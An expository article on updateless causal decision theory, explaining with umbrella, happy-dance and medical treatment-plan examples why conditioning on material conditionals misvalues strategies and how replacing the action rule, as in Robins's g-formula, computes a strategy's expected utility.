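# How updateless causal decision theory computes the expected utility of a strategy

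## Acts, strategies and causal models

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know for certain what its choice will lead to. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent ranks its options by what they would cause, ignoring anything else the choice might reveal. Updateless causal decision theory, also called policy-CDT or UCDT, applies the same standard to whole plans of the form "on seeing this, do that; on seeing the other, do something else". The agent ranks these plans using the beliefs it had before it saw anything, then acts on the best one. The usual causal formula cannot be applied directly to a plan that prescribes different acts in different circumstances, because the formula takes a single act as its input.

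### Two ways of supposing an act

An agent in decision theory has probabilities for how the world might be and a utility for each possible outcome. The utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act.

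That last "if" matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to this case. The student is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he doesn't. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without; failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

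So the probabilities must vary with the act, but decision theorists disagree about how. Evidential decision theory (EDT) computes expected utility by conditioning on the act. Conditioning on an event, the ordinary Bayesian way of revising beliefs, means discarding every possible world in which the event is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. An agent that conditions on its own act treats the act as evidence about which world it is in.

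An act can be evidence of an outcome that it does not cause. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer costs 10. The agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not, so conditioning on the act yields −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. But the agent is certain that abstaining would not protect it from cancer. Let p be its overall probability of having cancer. If smoking cannot change p, then smoking is worth 1 − 10p and abstaining is worth −10p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is. Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker would already have felt the desire, and that once the agent takes the desire into account, the act adds no further evidence. This reply may well rescue EDT here, but in making it they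 concede that an act's evidence about its own causes should not count in its favour, a principle that CDT builds in from the start.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Calculating influence requires a model of what influences what. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

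In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which first appeared in 1994, Pearl (2013) uses a barometer to explain why such a model needs two operations. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who forces the barometer to the same reading learns nothing about the weather. Conditioning on "the barometer reads low" doesn't distinguish these cases, so Pearl adds an operator, do(X = x), for setting a variable from outside. The operator removes X's table from the product, fixes X at x, and leaves every other table unchanged. This cuts the arrows into X, so variables upstream keep their probabilities and only those downstream can change.

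With the agent's act as a variable A in the model, its action node, the causal expected utility of a single act a is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(A = a)) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. EDT has the same formula with P(o | A = a) in place of P(o | do(A = a)). If the agent has already observed something, the observation goes behind the bar as well, which is how MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write both theories.

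Philosophers have also defined causal expected utility in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, there would be a million in it", while David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. These versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold. The graph version is convenient because every number in it comes from multiplying table entries.

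One of those tables belongs to the action node, whose parents are the things the agent observes before it acts. This table, the action rule, gives probabilities for the agent's own acts given what it observes. Some philosophers object to it. Isaac Levi, for example, holds that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for what it will do. The objection doesn't affect how CDT evaluates a single act, because do(A = a) deletes the action rule. The act's value therefore doesn't depend on what the agent expected itself to do.

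### An umbrella and a cloudy sky

A small example illustrates the method and its limits. An agent leaving the house can take an umbrella or leave it behind. The sky is cloudy with probability 0.4 and clear otherwise. Rain has probability 0.75 if the sky is cloudy and 0.125 if it is clear. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The agent sees the sky before it acts, so the graph has arrows from the sky to both the rain and the act. The rain and the act together determine the payoff.

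Under do(A = carry), the payoff is 8 whatever happens. Under do(A = leave), the probabilities for the sky stay at their priors, which the agent holds before observing anything, so the chance of rain is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.375. The day is dry with probability 0.625, which gives leaving the umbrella an expected utility of 6.25, less than the 8 from carrying it.

Conditioning on the act can reverse the ranking. Suppose the agent knows that it carries the umbrella on 90% of cloudy days and 40% of clear ones. It then leaves the umbrella behind on a cloudy day with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and on a clear day with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Given only that it leaves the umbrella, the sky is cloudy with probability 0.1, the chance of rain falls to 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1875, and the expected payoff rises to 8.125. Leaving the umbrella looks better than carrying it because an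 agent with these habits mostly leaves it under a clear sky. The umbrella has no effect on the sky, so the do-operator removes this inference from the act to the sky.

The disagreement disappears once the agent has looked at the sky. Pearl shows that, given the values of a variable's parents, it makes no difference whether someone set the variable or observed it. Under a cloudy sky, leaving the umbrella is worth 2.5 on either calculation, and carrying it is worth 8. Under a clear sky, leaving it is worth 8.75, and carrying it is still worth 8. An agent that looks before choosing will therefore carry the umbrella on cloudy days and leave it on clear ones.

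### Choosing a strategy from the prior

That agent's strategy is a function that assigns to each possible observation one of the acts available there. Many sources call it a policy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines it this way. With two possible skies and two acts, the umbrella problem has four strategies.

| Strategy | Under a cloudy sky | Under a clear sky | Single intervention with the same acts | Its value |
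|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | carry | carry | do(A = carry) | 8 |
| Never carry | leave | leave | do(A = leave) | 6.25 |
| Carry only if cloudy | carry | leave | none | – |
| Carry only if clear | leave | carry | none | – |

An updateless agent picks from this list by the prior alone. Abram Demski, a researcher who has written extensively on such theories, gave the definition in 2017. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he reserves "updateless" for the theory one gets by asking some other decision theory to choose a strategy "as soon as it is born". Updateless CDT is thus what a causal decision theorist arrives at when it must settle its whole strategy before any observation comes in. (The name "updateless decision theory" is older and covers proposals that are not causal at all.)

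The umbrella agent does perfectly well by looking first, but threats give one reason to choose a strategy from the prior instead. A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the agent to go through with it. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent that revises its beliefs and then picks the best remaining act will see only disadvantages in retaliating once someone has attacked, so anyone who foresees this can ignore the threat. An agent that chose its strategy from the prior can count the deterrent effect and then carry the strategy out. The umbrella case involves no deterrence, which makes it a good test. Whatever updateless CDT turns out to be, it should find "carry only if cloudy" at least as good as the constant strategies.

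It cannot do so with the single-act formula. The intervention do(A = carry) puts an umbrella in the agent's hand under every sky, and do(A = leave) removes it under every sky. Neither describes an agent that carries the umbrella in some worlds and leaves it in others. Nor does it help to mix the two. Let a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 decide between the interventions, so that the agent carries the umbrella exactly as often as the strategy would have it do. The average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6.25 = 6.95, which is worse than always carrying. The coin gets the frequency of the act right and loses its connection with the sky, and the whole benefit of the strategy lies in that connection. (One natural way to restore the connection makes the strategy worth 8.45.)

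One can of course write down what is wanted. For a strategy π,

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o | the agent follows π) · U(o),

but the words behind the bar are a placeholder. In *Understanding Trust* the corresponding formula conditions on the sentence "my policy is π", and its authors say plainly that they mean to avoid causal notions. A causal theory has to put something else there, or at least explain what causal operation the words stand for. Pearl's do(A = a) does not settle the matter by itself, since it was introduced as a way to hold a variable at one value.

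### The question in the 2017 exchange

Demski raised the difficulty on 17 November 2017 in *The Happy Dance Problem*, a LessWrong post whose ideas he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. In the problem, an agent may or may not receive a pile of money. If it does, it can either do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing, or refrain. Demski asked what the agent should suppose when it compares the strategies of dancing and not dancing before it learns whether there is any money. People working on updateless reasoning had focused on uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and had assumed they already knew how to define this for ordinary uncertainty about the world.

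The post starts from a probability distribution with no causal structure. A commenter objected, suggesting that more typical reasoning would use a causal model with an arrow from the money to the agent, and would represent a different hypothetical strategy as different behaviour at the agent's node. Demski asked what an updateless CDT would then look like. The commenter described a model in which some process has marked the nodes the agent controls, and the agent follows whichever function from states of knowledge to acts has the highest utility. Demski agreed that the theory needs some way of marking which variables the agent controls, but he saw another gap in the proposal and asked, "How do you calculate the expected utility of following a strategy?" He wrote that regular causal conditioning would not work because a strategy takes different actions in different worlds.

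The discussion under *The Happy Dance Problem* contains several candidate answers.

- Read the strategy as a set of material conditionals, "if there is money, the agent dances", and condition on their truth, which discards only the worlds where the money arrives and the agent does something else.
- Change the conditional probabilities of the act given its parents so that they match the strategy, an idea that Demski took from Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, where the probability of an act given an observation goes to one while the observation keeps its own probability.
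- Add a variable to the model whose value is the agent's entire strategy, and supply the probabilities of everything else given each of its values.
- Condition on observation counterfactuals, statements of what the agent would do on seeing the money, which are true or false even in worlds where no money appears.
- Condition on a logical statement about the agent's program, namely that it returns "dance" when its input is "money"; Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory in 2009, noted in a comment on Demski's post that he would have put it this way in his original account.

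## Treating the strategy as a set of if-then facts

The first candidate requires only the agent's prior. A material conditional, "if O then A", is false only when O is true and A is false, so it is either true or false in each possible world. This approach treats a strategy as a conjunction of these conditionals, one for each observation. For example, "carry only if cloudy" holds in two of the four combinations of sky and act. The strategy is therefore an ordinary event with a probability, and the agent can condition on it without using a causal graph.

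There is a serious argument that this procedure is right as well as easy. An agent that follows a strategy is certain to perform the prescribed act whenever it makes the observation. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) argue that a Bayesian with this kind of certainty must update by conditioning. They consider someone who learns "if A, then B" from a perfectly reliable source. If A guarantees B, the probability of B given A goes to one, so the probability of A without B goes to zero. The person has therefore learned an ordinary proposition, "not A, or B", and all the usual arguments for conditioning apply. Anyone who revises differently is open to a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Conditioning also changes the prior as little as possible, on one standard measure of the distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler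 divergence).

The method even passes the umbrella test. As assumed earlier, the agent carries its umbrella on 90% of cloudy days and 40% of clear ones. The worlds that fit "carry only if cloudy" are cloudy with an umbrella and clear without one, each with probability 0.36. Conditioning on them gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8.75 = 8.375, higher than for the other three strategies. But conditioning also raises the probability of a cloudy sky from 0.4 to 0.5. And for a constant strategy such as "never carry", the conditionals are together equivalent to the agent leaving the umbrella behind, so the method returns EDT's 8.125 and ranks never carrying above always carrying.

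### The happy dance, worked through

In the happy dance problem, the same oddity leads the agent to make the wrong choice. The agent receives money with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets 0. If it receives the money, it gets 1,000 if it doesn't dance and 900 if it does. *The Happy Dance Problem* uses a prior in which the agent expects to dance, with probability 0.4 of getting money and dancing and 0.1 of getting money and not dancing.

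To evaluate dancing, the agent conditions on "if there is money, I dance". This removes the 0.1 probability of money without a dance, and the agent divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. To evaluate not dancing, the agent removes the 0.4 probability of money with a dance and divides the rest by 0.6.

| World | Utility | Prior | Given "if money, dance" | Given "if money, no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
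| No money | 0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Money, no dance | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Money, dance | 900 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 460 | 400 | 166.67 |

So the agent decides to dance, although nothing in the story supports this. The dance doesn't bring the money, and nobody is watching to see whether the agent would dance. Dancing only lowers the payoff by 100 in the worlds where the money has already arrived. An agent that waited for the money and then compared 900 with 1,000 would not dance. The updateless agent's error is so large that it would still dance if the embarrassment lowered the payoff by 600.

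The error arises because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. Both strategies therefore count as followed in every world where no money arrives, so supposing either one rules out only worlds with money. Supposing the strategy of refusing to dance rules out more of them, because the agent had expected to dance. This makes money seem less likely, and the agent counts that against refusing.

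The bottom row of the table contains another symptom. Before choosing, the agent expects 460, yet it expects less than that from either strategy, although it must follow one or the other. With ordinary exclusive alternatives this could not happen, because the prior expectation is a weighted average of the expectations given each alternative. Here the alternatives overlap. One conditional has probability 0.9 and the other 0.6, and both are true in the half of the prior without money. (Replacing the agent's action rule instead gives 450 for dancing and 500 for not dancing, and 0.8 × 450 + 0.2 × 500 is 460, as it should be.)

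The fall in the probability of the observation is perfectly general. Let m be the prior probability of the observation, and let c be the probability that the agent performs the prescribed act given that observation. Conditioning on the material conditional deletes m(1 − c), so the observation's new probability is

m′ = mc / (1 − m(1 − c)).

This is smaller than m exactly when c < 1 − m(1 − c), which rearranges to c(1 − m) < 1 − m. If the observation was not already certain, that holds for every c below one, so the observation becomes less probable unless the agent was already sure to comply. In the happy dance, c is 0.8 for dancing and 0.2 for refraining, and the formula gives 0.444 and 0.167. Garrabrant has a simpler example with two observations and two acts, where all combinations are equally likely. Conditioning on the implication from one observation to one act lowers that observation's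 probability from 1/2 to 1/3, although, as he remarks, the choice of an act should not change it.

When a strategy covers several observations, each one keeps, after the deletions, a share of its probability equal to the agent's chance of complying there. The agent then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This shifts probability toward the observations on which the agent was more likely to comply anyway, which is why the probability of a cloudy sky rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

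### Learning a conditional and choosing one

Eva and colleagues defend the drop in the antecedent's probability, which they credit to Karl Popper and David Miller in 1983. They argue that learning that A guarantees B rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false. A should therefore become less probable, as any claim does when it turns out to imply more than was thought.

This defence is reasonable for learning. Suppose a bystander who shares the agent's prior learns only that the world is not one in which the agent gets money and dances. Most of the bystander's probability for the money was in that combination, so it would be odd for them to still think the money as likely as before. But the agent comparing strategies has not learned anything. It is asking what would happen if it followed one strategy or the other, so it should not lower the probability of money as if it had received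 evidence. The barometer is a fair comparison, since a low reading is evidence of a storm only for someone who didn't set it.

Even for learning, the matter is less settled than the Bayesian argument suggests. *Conditional learning through causal models* (Vandenburgh 2020) discusses a case from Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn in which someone learns that a party will be called off if it rains. Rain and the party were initially independent, each with probability 1/2. Conditioning on the material conditional lowers the probability of rain to 1/3, but learning that rain would cancel the party hardly seems a reason to think rain less likely.

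Vandenburgh contrasts this case with a medical test that always detects a disease but also gives false positives. A patient who learns "if the test is positive, the disease is present" should think a positive result less likely than before, because false positives have been ruled out. Vandenburgh attributes the difference to the causal structure. Rain is a cause of the cancellation, so the conditional describes what rain leads to and doesn't change the probability of rain. A positive test is an effect of the disease, so the conditional rules out other causes of a positive result.

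When applied to strategies, this distinction undercuts the proposal's main attraction. A strategy's conditionals run from what the agent sees to what it does, and the observation is a cause of the act, so they are more like the party example than the test example. One possible fix, which Vandenburgh attributes to Richard Bradley, is to condition on the material conditional while requiring the observation to keep its prior probability. This would give the right answer in the happy dance example. In the medical case, it would hold the chance of a positive result fixed and so make the disease more likely, even though improving a test doesn't make people ill. Whether to impose the requirement depends on the direction of causation, which a probability distribution alone doesn't specify.

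### An agent that knows what it will do

A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* raised another objection to the example, asking how the prior can give a probability of 0.4 to an updateless agent getting money and dancing when such an agent would presumably never dance. Demski had made much the same complaint in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He called the standard smoking problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion tend to smoke and also that they follow EDT, which would lead them to abstain in that problem.

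Demski conceded that this was a serious issue, which he had noticed only after writing the post. His initial defence was that the earlier complaint concerned agents that learn. An agent that keeps revising its beliefs has little excuse for being badly wrong about its own behaviour, but an updateless agent acts on a fixed prior, which may be inaccurate. He didn't find this very satisfying, since being wrong about oneself seems a particularly damning failure. One could instead build the prior with something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) developed the idea for game theory, so that an agent could treat the other players as an ordinary part of its environment.

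The mistake remains even if the prior must be self-confirming, meaning that an agent evaluating strategies from this prior chooses what it expected to choose. The original numbers fail this requirement, because an agent whose prior gives dancing a probability of 0.8 would, on the calculation above, always dance. If the agent is instead certain that it will dance if the money comes, money with a dance has probability 0.5. Conditioning on "if money, dance" then deletes no worlds and gives an expected utility of 450. Conditioning on "if money, no dance" deletes every world with money and gives 0, so the agent dances, as it expected to.

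If the prior leaves a 1% chance of refraining when there is money, dancing is worth about 448 and refraining about 10, so the result doesn't depend on strict certainty.

Now suppose the agent is certain it will not dance. Refraining is worth 500. Dancing is worth 0 because all the money is in the deleted worlds, so the agent refrains. Both priors are self-confirming, because the agent prefers whichever strategy it is certain it will follow. It prefers to dance if its prior probability of dancing, given the money, is above about 0.54, and prefers not to if that probability is lower.

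The self-knowledge objection therefore succeeds only against the particular numbers in the problem. The difficulty remains, because an agent can know exactly what it will do and still dance for no reason.

### Choosing the best self-confirming prior

Demski raised the natural objection that the agent, or whoever designs it, should select the prior on which it does not dance, because an expectation of 500 beats one of 450. He answered that this brings in a different counterfactual. Comparing 450 with 500 now means comparing what the world would be like if each self-confirming prior held, instead of conditioning one distribution on two events.

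His answer seems correct, but it relies on extra information. Both priors give the money a probability of 0.5 because someone decided that the chance of money stays the same when the agent's expectations about dancing change. Conditioning on the material conditional got this fact wrong. If a rich benefactor paid only dancers, the two priors would also have to differ in the probability of money, and a designer could not tell from the original distribution over money and dancing which case they were in.

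Demski also conjectured that the material conditional would run into some further trouble even after this repair, though he left room for a proof that it matches another definition once one handles self-knowledge properly. The umbrella problem bears out the conjecture. Let the prior be certain of each of the four strategies in turn, and let the agent evaluate all of them by conditioning. (It has to skip any strategy whose conditionals have probability zero.)

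| Strategy the agent is certain it will follow | Its expected utility | Strategy that conditioning ranks highest | Expected utility after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 8 | always carry, in a tie | 8 |
| Never carry | 6.25 | carry only if cloudy | 8.75 |
| Carry only if cloudy | 8.45 | never carry | 8.75 |
| Carry only if clear | 5.8 | always carry | 8 |

The third row shows the method failing on the best strategy, which is worth 8.45. An agent that is certain to carry the umbrella under clouds assigns no probability to cloudy days without it. When this agent supposes that it never carries an umbrella, it rules out every cloudy world, and the remaining clear ones are worth 8.75. It would therefore abandon the best strategy and never carry an umbrella. So the prior that goes with the best strategy is not self-confirming, and a search among self-confirming priors cannot find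 it. Among priors on which the agent is certain of its strategy, only "always carry" is self-confirming, and only because of a tie. Allowing the agent to be unsure of its strategy helps a little. A prior on which it carries the umbrella on about 93% of cloudy days and never on clear ones is self-confirming and worth about 8.29, which is still less than 8.45.

Demski listed other difficulties that arise when reflective oracles supply the prior. If a predictor forecasts the agent by consulting the same oracle, then selecting a self-confirming prior also selects the forecast. But if the predictor instead recomputes the oracle in a slightly different way, the selection could give intuitively wrong results about what the predictor will do. The agent might also observe the oracle's answers. It would then be unclear what kind of function a strategy is, because one of its inputs already depends on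 what the agent will choose.

He was also open to the idea that the argument goes wrong at the start by giving the agent probabilities for its own acts, which is close to an old objection of Levi's. On one view he mentions, the decision is made when the self-confirming prior is constructed, and nothing remains to be decided afterwards. The happy dance case offers some support for doing without such probabilities. The 0.8 chance of dancing affects the calculation only by fixing how many worlds with money each conditional deletes. The values of 450 and 500 follow from the payoffs and the even chance of money, whatever probability the agent gives to dancing.

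## Replacing the rule that links observation to act

All of an agent's forecasts of its own behaviour are in one table of its causal model, the action rule. If these forecasts should not affect a strategy's value, the natural remedy is to replace that table with the strategy and leave every other table unchanged. This is called rule replacement, and it requires only multiplying table entries.

### The value of the umbrella strategy

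In the umbrella problem, the probability of a complete day is a product of three entries:

P(sky) · P(act | sky) · P(rain | sky).

To evaluate a strategy s, the agent replaces the middle entry with 1 if the act is s(sky) and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the entries again, weights each possible day's payoff by the new product, and adds the results. The table shows this calculation for "carry only if cloudy", starting from an agent that carries its umbrella on 90% of cloudy days and 40% of clear ones.

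| Sky | Act | Weather | Payoff | Prior | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | carry | rain | 8 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Cloudy | carry | dry | 8 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Cloudy | leave | rain | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Cloudy | leave | dry | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Clear | carry | rain | 8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Clear | carry | dry | 8 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Clear | leave | rain | 0 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Clear | leave | dry | 10 | 0.315 | 0.525 |
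| Expected payoff | | | | 8.05 | 8.45 |

Cloudy days have a total probability of 0.4 in both columns. Replacement moved probability only between rows with the same sky, from leaving to carrying under clouds and from carrying to leaving under a clear sky. Conditioning on the material conditionals also moved probability from clear skies to cloudy ones, which is why it gave 8.375.

The prior column also results from replacing the rule. The agent's present habits are a probabilistic rule, and putting that rule back into the model changes nothing and gives an expected utility of 8.05. The habits can therefore be compared directly with the strategies, and this agent would gain 0.4 by adopting the best strategy.

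A general formula follows in a few steps. Let o now stand for an observation (in the formula for a single act it stood for an outcome), and let h stand for any hidden facts that bear on the outcome u. After replacement, the probability of seeing o and getting u is

P_s(o, u) = Σₕ P(h, o) · P(u | h, o, s(o)).

Since P(h, o) is P(o) · P(h | o), the factor P(o) comes out in front:

P_s(o, u) = P(o) · Σₕ P(h | o) · P(u | h, o, s(o)).

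The remaining sum is the probability of u when the agent has seen o and an intervention sets its act to s(o). This holds because the act does not affect the observation, so the intervention leaves both P(o) and P(h | o) at their prior values. With a single decision that is automatic, because the agent observes before it acts and the graph has no loops. Averaging the utilities gives

EU(s) = Σₒ P(o) · E[U | o, do(A = s(o))].

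The expected utility of "carry only if cloudy" is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8.75 = 8.45, as in the table. In the happy dance problem, dancing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 900 = 450 and not dancing has one of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so the agent does not dance.

### One intervention for each observation

The formula uses only ordinary interventions on the act, one for each observation, and weights each by the probability of that observation. Demski's claim in *The Happy Dance Problem* that "regular causal conditioning is out" is right about any single do(A = a), but not about this weighted sum.

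The weights alone don't determine the expected utility. Choosing between the two interventions by coin gave the same weights but an expected utility of only 6.95, because that calculation used the utility of leaving the umbrella averaged over the possible skies, which is 6.25. The formula uses the utility of leaving it under a clear sky, which is 8.75, because the strategy leaves it only when the sky is clear.

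The act also remains informative about the sky once the strategy is in place, because the arrow from the sky to the act is still in the graph, with a new table attached. Under do(A = carry), someone who sees the agent with an umbrella learns nothing about the sky, and the chance of rain stays at 0.375. Under "carry only if cloudy", the same observer can infer that it is cloudy, and the chance of rain given the umbrella is 0.75.

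Each term in the sum depends on what the strategy prescribes for only one observation, so an agent can find the best strategy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. With ten possible observations and two acts, it makes ten comparisons instead of evaluating 1,024 strategies. An agent that looked first would choose the same acts, so updateless CDT and ordinary CDT agree in the umbrella and happy dance problems. They agree because P(o) is the same for every strategy. Using the same P(o) is harmless when the observation comes from the weather, but it gives the wrong answer when a predictor decides what the agent will see by forecasting its strategy.

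### Treatment plans

Statisticians worked out this calculation long before anyone asked about updateless agents, because doctors follow strategies. A doctor rarely decides in advance to give a drug at every visit regardless of the patient's condition. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) describes how Robins, who trained as a physician, took up the problem in 1982, partly because he had adjusted treatments himself as patients' symptoms and test results changed.

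Robins published his solution, the g-formula, in 1986. The "g" refers to generalised treatment regimes, which include dynamic ones, where a later treatment depends on how the patient responded to an earlier one. Richardson and Rotnitzky give the example of HIV patients who all receive a drug at first and continue only if their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, is still low. With two possible treatments at each of two times and a test result of high or low in between, there are eight regimes, four of which use the test result. They add that the best regime is almost always dynamic, because a doctor has to stop a drug that turns out to be toxic.

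Robins also wrote the probability of an outcome under a regime, with "g =" after the conditioning bar. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Pearl's 1995 notation was identical except for the word "do". An operation that covers whole strategies is therefore older than the do-operator. Holding a treatment at one value is the special case in which the strategy ignores everything the doctor sees.

In *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, a paper dating from 1995, Pearl and Robins (2013) define a conditional plan as a list of functions, one for each variable the planner controls. Each function takes the observations as input and returns the value to give its variable. It may not use an observation that its variable influences, since the planner would then have to know the effect of a treatment before choosing it. Apart from the medical vocabulary,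 a conditional plan is a strategy in the sense of updateless CDT.

*Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (Tian 2012, first published in 2008) gives the calculation in its most general form. The analyst replaces each action variable's table with a new one, which may fix a value, apply a function to the observations, or choose at random with probabilities that depend on the observations. The analyst keeps all the other tables and adds up the result.

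Tian also changes the graph by deleting every arrow into the action variable and then drawing an arrow to it from each variable that the new rule uses, which need not be one of the old parents. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of a school that offers after-hours tutoring. At first, the motivated students take it. The school then considers making tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closing it to everyone else. In the graph for the new rule, an arrow from previous grades to tutoring replaces the arrow from motivation.

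This helps with a doubt that Demski raised about the proposal. He thought it unclear how to define updateless CDT when the agent's observations are not the same as the parents of its action node. Tian's procedure handles that case without difficulty, as long as someone has specified what the agent observes. If a hidden mood used to influence the act, the new rule removes that influence. If the agent has noticed something that it used to ignore, the new rule can make use of it. (Deciding which nodes belong to the agent in the first place is a harder matter, and the procedure takes that as given.)

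### What has to stay the same

The calculation depends on the assumption that the other tables stay the same when the action rule changes. Tian calls this modularity. Each table describes a separate process, and changing one leaves the others working as before. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment* (2010) derives Robins's formula within decision theory from a similar condition called stability, which relates how the variables behave with intervention to how they behave without it.

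The assumption is easy to accept for the umbrella, because clouds produce rain in the same way whatever the agent's policy on umbrellas. It is less secure for the tutoring scheme, since students who know that low grades bring compulsory tutoring might work harder to avoid it. The table for grades would then change with the rule, and the result would be wrong even if every step of the calculation were correct. Rule replacement doesn't test for this, because whoever draws the graph has already assumed that nothing else responds to the strategy.

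Statisticians also have to work out the tables from data on what doctors did, often with important variables missing, a problem that decision theorists can mostly ignore. This is harder for strategies than for fixed acts. Tian shows that data can be enough to determine the effect of every fixed sequence of treatments but not the effect of a plan whose second treatment depends on an observation. Correa and Bareinboim report that Pearl and Robins reached an incorrect conclusion in one of their paper's examples because they overlooked that a new rule can add arrows to a graph, whereas fixing a value only deletes them.

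An agent with a complete causal model can multiply the entries in its tables, but it needs an entry for every act it might consider, including acts it is certain it won't perform. Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, require that doctors sometimes followed the plan in every situation that arose where it applied, because otherwise the data contain nothing about the plan's results. Similarly, if an agent is certain to carry its umbrella under clouds, its probability distribution doesn't define the probability of getting wet on a cloudy day without one. The agent can still evaluate "never carry", because its causal model gives the chance of rain under clouds and the payoff for being caught in it without an umbrella.

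### Several decisions in a row

When an agent decides more than once, its earlier acts can affect its later observations. The formula with a fixed P(o) no longer applies to those later observations, but the procedure is the same. The agent replaces the action rule at every decision and keeps the other tables. For two decisions, if nothing except what the agent has already seen or done influences its acts, the sum is

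EU(s) = Σ P(o₁) · P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · E[U | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂],

where the sum runs over both observations, a₁ is s₁(o₁) and a₂ is s₂(o₁, o₂). The second function does not need a₁ as an input because the strategy has already fixed it. If hidden variables also influence the acts, they join the sum as additional variables, each with its own table.

Gill and Robins describe this calculation as a simulation. In their example, patients with AIDS receive one drug at the start. Some weeks later, a doctor measures the oxygen in their blood and decides how much of another drug to give. To simulate a plan, one sets the first dose, draws an oxygen level from its distribution given that dose, looks up the second dose in the plan, and draws survival or death from its distribution given both doses and the oxygen level. The value of the plan is the long-run frequency of survival over repeated simulations.

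Some invented numbers show how the weights change. Suppose a patient responds with probability 0.6 if treated at the start and 0.2 if not. Survival depends on the response and on whether treatment continues. Among patients who respond, 90% survive if the doctor stops treatment and 80% if the doctor continues it, because the drug has side effects. Among those who do not respond, 40% survive without further treatment and 60% with it.

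| Later treatment | Survival if treated at the start | Survival if not treated at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Only without a response | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Only after a response | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The best strategy is to treat at the start and continue only if the patient does not respond, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 apply only to patients treated at the start, because the first decision changes how likely a response is. The doctor can avoid comparing all eight plans by working backwards, first finding the best later treatment for each response and then the best initial treatment given those choices. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that Robins reinvented this method, known as dynamic programming, in 1989 without knowing of Richard Bellman's earlier work on it.

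### Intervening on a whole strategy or on the next act

An agent facing a sequence of decisions could evaluate its next act alone or its whole future strategy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found that this choice matters for EDT but not for CDT. In their example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An evidential agent that conditions on its whole strategy, which includes not petting any kitten, treats that strategy as evidence that it is healthy and doesn't go to the doctor. An evidential agent that conditions only on its next act goes to the doctor. The causal agent goes to the doctor and pets the kitten.

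By the theorem for CDT, given a fixed history, intervening on the whole future strategy gives the agent's next observation the same probability as intervening on the next act alone. The proof expands this probability over the hidden state of the world and multiplies the probability tables for all future observations. The next observation does not depend on the ones that follow it, so summing over those gives 1 and their tables drop out. This leaves the agent's belief about the hidden state, given its history, and the table for the next observation.

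Rule replacement from the prior can disagree with this step-by-step version of CDT, because Everitt and colleagues' causal agent treats an act as evidence about the hidden state only after performing it. The value of a strategy is a recursion through these successive beliefs, so the evidence from each act affects the calculation at the next step.

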